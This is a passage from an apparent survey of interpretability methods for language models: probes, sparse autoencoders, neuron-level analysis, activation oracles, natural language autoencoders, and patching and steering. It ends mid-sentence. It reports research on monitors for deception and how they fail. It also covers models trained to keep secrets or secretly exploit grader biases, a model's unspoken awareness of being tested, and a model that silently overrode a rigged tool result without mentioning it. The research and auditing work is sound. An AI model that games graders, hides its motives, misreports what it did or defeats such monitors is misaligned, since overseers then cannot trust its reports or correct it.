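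Whether that is good enough depends on how rare deception is. If 100 of a million replies are deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance too weak for a robust defence. Barez and colleagues similarly accept probes for early detection and triage, but not as a basis for judging whether a model is safe.

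Companies now use probes in roughly that role, mostly to detect misuse by users rather than deception by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of harmless tokens dilutes the signal from a brief harmful passage. Designs that rely on the highest-scoring tokens did better, but the probes also needed varied training data. The accurate arrangement that used the least compute had a probe handle most cases and pass the doubtful ones to a language model. Google used these findings when it put probes into public versions of Gemini.

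Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), works similarly. A first stage that needs little compute screens all of Claude's traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The system combines probes on Claude's activations with separate classifiers that read the text. The full system used about one fortieth as much compute as Anthropic's single large classifier and refused 0.05 percent of requests in real traffic. These figures are for the combination, so they don't show how well the probes would do alone. Probes save compute because they use activations the model already computes to produce a reply, whereas a monitor that reads text has to run a second model.

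All of these results hold for a particular version of a model. Further training may change the activations enough that a probe stops detecting a behaviour the model still has. Somebody may also change a model deliberately to make a probe fail. Engineers therefore have to test a probe again on each new version, because good results on the old one are weak evidence that it will still work.

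## Features, neurons and circuits: breaking activations into parts

Probes and lenses pick out particular pieces of information from an activation. Other methods try to split the activation into all the concepts it contains, called features, without a list of what to look for. The obvious candidates for features are the model's neurons, the entries of the longer list inside each MLP. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so this list, unlike the residual stream, can't be rotated without changing the model. If any single numbers in a model mean something on their own, they are probably the neurons.

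### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

For years, the evidence suggested that individual neurons were hard to interpret. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata recalls two studies from 2023. In one, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

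The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference when few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks and suggested that it may also happen in real ones.

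For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three topics:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each of the three topics has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. But neuron 1 responds to all three and neuron 2 to two of them, so anyone who studied the neurons one at a time would find none that responds to only one topic.

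*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the inputs that activate it have something in common that the researcher has missed. A commenter on the post gives the example of a neuron that activates more when a physical system is warmer, but also when two separate gases mix. Entropy increases in both cases, but a researcher who had never heard of entropy would think the neuron was responding to two unrelated things.

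### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. The idea descends from research on vision in the 1990s, which explained how cells in the visual cortex respond by supposing that the brain represents a scene with a few active cells out of many. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, save the activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few parts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

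z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation x into a much longer list z, and the function f sets most of the entries to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions in the amounts that z specifies, plus a constant. The result, x̂, is the reconstruction. Training looks for the matrices and constants that minimise

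loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z and multiplies the sum by λ, so a larger λ gives fewer and weaker features. Some variants, such as TopK, drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table, each entry of b_enc is −0.2, and b_dec is zero. A text about cats produces the activation (2, 0). Multiplying it by the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. The encoder subtracts 0.2 from each and sets negative numbers to zero, so z is (1.8, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the second term is 0.18 and the loss is 0.22.

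A text with the same amount of "cats" and half as much "cars" gives the activation (1.5, 0.87). The products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so z is (1.3, 0, 0), and its value for "cars" is 0 even though that feature was active. The two active features overlap, and two dimensions are too few to keep them apart. Real activations have many more dimensions in which to separate features. Korznikov and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, using autoencoders with 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

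The features come without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. A second language model then uses only this description to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature. This second model's accuracy is the feature's automated interpretability score.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

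An autoencoder splits up an activation at one point in the model, but it doesn't describe the computation that produced the activation. Researchers describe that computation with transcoders, which have the same two steps but predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. If researchers replace all the MLPs with transcoders, they get a replacement model made of named features.

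The replacement makes it possible to calculate how strongly one feature affects another. Researchers hold the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model's run. In the simplest case, the contribution of a feature to a later one is then

a · (d · e)

where a is how active the earlier feature is, d is its decoder direction, and e is the encoder direction of the later feature. If a is 2 and d · e is 0.6, the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later one's input. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the logits, with the weak ones left out. It also has "error nodes", which stand for whatever part of the original MLPs' output the transcoders failed to reproduce.

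In the best-known example, published in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated another group of features that made the names of capitals more likely. Both groups fed features that promoted the word "Austin", while a weaker connection went directly from Dallas to Austin. According to the graph, then, the answer depended on an unstated middle step, Texas. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

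A graph of this kind applies to only one prompt. The quantity d · e, which researchers call a virtual weight, stays the same from text to text, but drawing a single diagram for all prompts from these weights is difficult. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. All the connections pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so some features have large virtual weights between them that do nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A diagram that included every virtual weight would suggest functions that the model doesn't have.

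### Findings about the model or about its imitation?

Cammarata complains that researchers who use autoencoders train a second network to approximate the language model and then study that second network. An autoencoder does read the model's activations directly, but its list of features comes from its own training, so it is fair to ask how much of the list describes the original model.

The reconstruction is always imperfect. A common measure is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always guesses the average activation. One of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained reached 0.85 on Gemma. Even at that level, the missing part can affect the model's predictions a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with a reconstruction typically makes the model predict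 text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on autoencoders, agreed with the general point but replied that such conversions to compute are hard to make. He guessed that the tools can be useful anyway. The estimate is for 2024 autoencoders, and newer ones may do less damage.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions; one matched only 3. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in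 real models, TopK found 43 percent and the other three found 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all of those were common directions, but a safety team may be looking for a rare one.

The list of features also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers they started from. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. TopK autoencoders, which did best on the artificial data, varied more on real models than an older type did. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

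### Autoencoders on random networks

The most awkward finding is that autoencoder features from a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, can score about as well as features from a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and scored the features in the usual way. The scores were about equal for the largest model, and the gap was wider for small models.

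A random network can have readable features because random weights still turn the same word into the same vector each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for that word, and a feature that responds only to "serendipitous" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this with a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores dropped to near chance. They also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

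So the scores don't distinguish a trained model from a random one, but the features often do, which is the defenders' best reply. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the features of a randomised Pythia model with those of the original and found only small similarities. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the random-network test on GPT-2 and again found high scores, but the random network's features didn't recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from another starting point. They therefore suggest recurrence as an additional test. For an autoencoder trained on images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found measures that clearly separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones, but the untrained autoencoder did better on one popular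 measure.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one baseline, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. It also did about as well at detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

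These figures are less damning than they look, because "close" was defined fairly loosely. A direction could move until its cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8. That leaves a component of length 0.6 that training can point anywhere, while two random directions in a space this large have a similarity of around 0.02, so the baseline could learn quite a lot. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Even 0.6 is uncomfortably high for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against" the tools.

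In the Dallas example, the researchers changed the original model's activations and got the answer they had predicted, so the finding that the model passes through something like "Texas" doesn't depend on trusting the transcoder. It is less clear whether the particular Texas features are units that the model itself uses, since the editing results suggest that partly arbitrary directions can often change a model's answer in the intended way.

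### The return to neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the second model had been unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in 2019. The circuit was in an image classifier, where a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could reassemble it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. When Cammarata retrained the classifier on the same data with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

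Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. A neuron in a modern model can have positive or negative values, and each sign is a pole. On this account, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing is a neuron's job branching out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

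*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion from Goodfire, tested the idea on another Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' neurons to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were polysemantic. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied. With only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom comes close to a neuron's topic. More impressively, the agents could use the descriptions to write texts that activated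 neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shifts the focus from what makes a neuron fire to what it contributes. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it fires for the Gospel of John. It looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

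The claim is about concepts a neuron contributes at once, so a neuron that contributed one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others would not contradict it. The 1 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons are polysemantic in the old sense. The figure also relies on the lens, which can't name every concept.

### What would change, and what the sceptics say

If the neuron researchers are right, the objection about a second model mostly no longer applies. A neuron is part of the original model, so researchers wouldn't need to worry about reconstruction error or about features that vanish when they retrain an autoencoder. They could also follow the same neuron before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this and found that it helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers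 had hidden in a model. Neurons also detected harmful text without labelled examples. They generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than trained classifiers, so a company that already has good probes would gain little from switching. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) therefore measured how many neurons 23 models must keep for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, which fits the claim that neurons are sparse. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. A full account of how a large model chose one word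 could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of descriptions, though this doesn't show that any single neuron is hard to read. The group also points out that Goodfire left one always-on expert out of the pruning. Including that expert's neurons raises the share the model kept from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. People want interpretability largely for unanticipated situations, so testingthewaters proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This seems to me the more serious worry for safety, because a description based on ordinary text may be accurate nearly all the time and still fail on the prompts an attacker would choose.

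Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting well-trained models to use something like superposition in the residual stream, where they need more compression, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. Older evidence fits this fairly well. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found the coordinates of the residual stream no more interpretable than random directions. If Linsefors is right, interpretable neurons would explain what each MLP adds to the stream, but a researcher with only an activation from the stream would still have a sum of many such contributions, mixed with the output of attention.

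## Language models trained to describe activations

Researchers can give a whole activation vector to a second language model and have it write a description, instead of splitting the vector into parts. Unlike a probe or a lens, a language model can write full sentences about anything, which is convenient but also means that the description can be made up. Below, the target model is the one that produced the activation, and the describing model is the one that writes the description.

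### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

The simplest method, Patchscopes, requires no training. A researcher runs the target model on a text and saves one activation, then runs the describing model on a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of its activations with the saved one. The text this model then generates is the description. According to the activation verbalization paper by Millicent Li and colleagues discussed earlier, the two models are usually the same. If they differ, researchers must first fit a matrix and a constant that translate one model's activations into the other's.

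A model not trained for this task has never processed activations inserted in such an unusual place, so Pan and colleagues trained one to answer questions about them, a task they called LatentQA. They saved activations from conversations in which an assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. They then inserted these activations into the describing model with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and trained it to give the answer, which they knew from the instructions.

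Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples. Besides Pan and colleagues' questions, the examples included yes-or-no questions about many kinds of text and exercises in predicting the words before or after the saved activations. The prompt to an activation oracle contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

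h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The program scales v to the same length as h before adding it. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 10), the program adds (0, 5) to h and gets (3, 9).

Patchscopes and the trained methods both read the target's latent space directly, because they take its activations as data. They write to the describing model's latent space, and the target runs as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one set, each model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, where models follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent. Other methods use only the model's text.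 One of them has the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best text-only method on only two of the three secret-keeping tests.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and an auditor often doesn't know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs no questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text.

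A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer, AV, receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation z, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor, AR, takes only this text and produces a vector AR(z). Training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where the average is over activations h from a large collection of texts and over the explanations z that the verbalizer writes for them. Every activation is first scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with a smaller error more likely.

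This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point. Training on the summaries alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

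Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. In the toy model, suppose the verbalizer writes "a recipe" for prompt A's activation, "a football report" for B's and "a will" for C's. The reconstructor can learn which phrase goes with which vector and rebuild all three perfectly, even though none of the prompts is about food, football or wills.

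In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained one NLA for a small Qwen model in the usual way and another on starting descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The second reached an explained variance of 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that may be most of what the reconstructor needs. When the starting descriptions contained only a paragraph about the last token, the NLA still reached 0.67. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the rest of an explanation is true.

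More encouragingly, when Claude worked a love of Carthage into every starting description in the same experiments, reinforcement learning removed almost all of it, presumably because it took up space without helping to rebuild the activation.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A method can use activations and still give answers that could be worked out from the input text. Millicent Li and colleagues found reason to suspect this of LatentQA, because the text alone did as well as the activations or better in their comparison. (Patchscopes did much worse, averaging 38 percent with Llama 3 and 27 percent with Ministral.) Li and colleagues then trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model. On four of the six kinds of question, this did about as well as the LatentQA-trained model or better. A model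 trained to describe activations could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Millicent Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target on their biographies. Neither method identified any attribute correctly. When instead only the describing model had learned about these people, the LatentQA-trained model gave the correct attribute 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, even though the target had no such information to pass on. Some of these answers must have been correct by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

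The failure in the first experiment may not be entirely due to the describing models. In a related test, a linear probe on the target's activations also reached only 18 to 38 percent accuracy, so the facts may have been hard to extract by any method. Karvonen and colleagues report that their more broadly trained oracles did recover biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model.

The secret words are better evidence that information in a description comes from the activations, because they don't appear in the prompts. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a secret-keeping version and had an NLA describe the difference. They recovered the secret word for most of the models.

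The evidence from ordinary models is more mixed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of an old book and an essay writer's native language. They worded each question 32 ways, and with almost every wording Qwen guessed better from NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations than from the document itself. The activations therefore seem to hold information that Qwen can't report when asked. But some of the gain may come from the NLA's training, which began with imitating descriptions by a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

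Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, was much more accurate than Qwen, so an auditor with a strong enough model may learn as much by having it read the text. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In that study, several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than using the transcript alone.

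### Whether a model describes itself best

If a describing model's own knowledge interferes with its descriptions, one possible remedy is to use a copy of the target model, which has the same knowledge. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models on three tasks: describing what activates a feature, predicting what happens when researchers patch an activation, and predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer. They also checked whether training on features carried over to whole activations.

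| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | Trained model from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features (judge's score out of 100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 70 |
| Describing whole activations (correlation × 100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 21 |
| Predicting the effect of patching (percent exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64 | 54 |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint (percent exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83 | 58 |

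Without this training, Qwen was exactly right only 5 percent of the time about patching and 9 percent about hints, so an untrained model's reports about itself cannot replace a trained model's.

Belinda Li and colleagues call the copy's advantage "privileged access". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage "follows from the architecture". A copy already computes in the same activation space as the target, whereas another model has to learn a translation first. Singh and colleagues see no reason to call this introspection in the psychological sense.

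The detailed results fit the reply well. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target but not a copy, scored 49 on whole activations, almost the same as the copy. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 13, but rose to 34 when Belinda Li and colleagues first fitted a mapping between the two activation spaces. They suggest that similar activations predict good explanations.

In the last row of the table, the explaining model receives only text, so translation can't account for the result and the task isn't direct reading. But a copy of Qwen can find out what Qwen would answer by working through the question itself. Singh and colleagues discuss this possibility, called self-simulation, in connection with a similar experiment. The dispute matters less to an auditor than the practical result that a copy or close relative of the target describes it better than a stronger but unrelated model.

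### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to study an early version that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, Russian appeared in the explanations well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In all five transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the explanations included the language the model would switch to and rarely any other foreign language.

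This led the team to suspect faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. The discovery is good evidence for the explanations because it doesn't depend on trusting the NLA.

In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the features for the tool's result. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the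 mismatch, but they did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

They also tested an explanation by intervention. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

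### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The most important safety use was looking for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, the team took 50 random tokens from the model's replies and had a grader check the explanation of each. They counted the transcript as "aware" if at least one explanation referred to a test.

According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in any of them. The figure was 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1 percent for real conversations on Claude's website.

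These percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. Each transcript has explanations for 50 tokens, so if flags were independent, a rate of only 0.6 percent per explanation would flag about 26 percent of transcripts. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the explanations showed suspicion, partly because few of the 50 tokens were near the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one condition with another.

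Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected under three conditions. It was generally higher on tests than in real use. It fell or stayed the same when Claude rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. On all six tests they tried, it rose when the researchers steered the model towards a direction for "being tested" and fell when they steered it away.

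The first two checks are less conclusive than they look because they change the text. A verbalizer would produce the same pattern if it recovered the style of a benchmark question from the activation and then itself inferred that this must be a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbalizer receives only one activation, but they admit that it could infer more than the activation contains. Steering avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. It shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction when researchers add it, but not that the model had the thought on its own.

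### An auditing game

To test against a known answer, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it, like one of the models in the lens experiments, to secretly exploit its graders' supposed biases. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes because a fictional study in its training data reported that graders like chocolate. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits.

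Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found an explanation that referred to known biases of graders.

This is an advantage, but the agents still failed more than five times out of six and didn't find significantly more of the odd habits. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

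The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained traces of the fictional study. Its descriptions of biased graders may have come from those traces as well as from the activation. An auditor looking for a hidden motive may not mind, since the knowledge came from the investigated model either way. But the source matters for a claim about what the model was computing at a particular token.

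### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. According to Anthropic figures cited by Zhang and Turner, 64 percent of this NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of its claims about particular people or things and 24 percent of its claims about details.

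The NLAs that Anthropic released for public models look worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the passage being explained contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the NLAs' claims. The judge checked every claim against the passage, so a true claim about the model's own reasoning could also count as unsupported. The explanations were still informative. A second language model, given only an explanation, picked the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

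Researchers have found different effects of further training on false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three public models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They propose a different training signal that kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

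Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read explanations for their themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. They also recommend confirming anything important by another method. Explaining every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so an NLA is better for suggesting hypotheses than for continuous monitoring.

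Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the inventions by adding, at the end of training, a reward from a language model that checked the claims against the text. Accuracy improved substantially. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged instead. The checking model could judge only claims that the text confirmed or contradicted, so under its instructions it neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the target's inner state.

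## Changing activations, and changing the weights behind them

In several experiments described so far, researchers changed a model's activations and observed its answer, as when they swapped "spider" for "ant". Some researchers do this to find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour, and others simply to change the behaviour. Because the operations are nearly the same, a change in behaviour is easily mistaken for proof that one has found its cause.

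### Patching and ablation

Activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites that component's activation with the saved one:

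h(Colosseum) ← h(Eiffel Tower)

The later layers run as usual. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

It is also possible to patch only part of an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, patching along v from text A into text B gives

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along v, so B's activation gets A's amount of v and is otherwise unchanged. This suits researchers who expect a concept to correspond to a direction rather than a whole component.

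Ablation removes what a component contributes. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero, but zero may be a value that the component never produces. Researchers therefore often use its average over many texts instead:

h ← 0, or h ← average of h

The choice of replacement value can greatly affect the result. In the toy model, the first coordinate of the final activation is 3, 1 and 4 for prompts A, B and C. Setting it to zero for prompt A lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.88 to 0.27, so the coordinate looks crucial. Setting it to its average, 2.67, lowers the probability only to 0.84. For prompt B, setting it to the average raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.66 and changes the answer. A report that "ablating" something had little effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers put in its place.

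### Steering vectors

The commonest way to get a steering vector is to take a difference of means. For sycophancy, a researcher collects some replies that flatter the user and some that don't, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

v = (average of h over flattering replies) − (average of h over plain replies)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Suppose two flattering replies have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two plain ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so their difference, v, is (3, −1). With α at 0.5, the program adds (1.5, −0.5) to each activation. A negative α should make the replies blunter.

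The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the flattering replies are also longer and more cheerful, v will partly encode length and cheerfulness too. Using the same questions for both sets helps, but flattery and cheerfulness may still be hard to separate.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

In the toy model, an added vector can produce an answer by a route the model doesn't normally take. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a direction can fail in the same way, even though it uses only values from real runs.

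Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs

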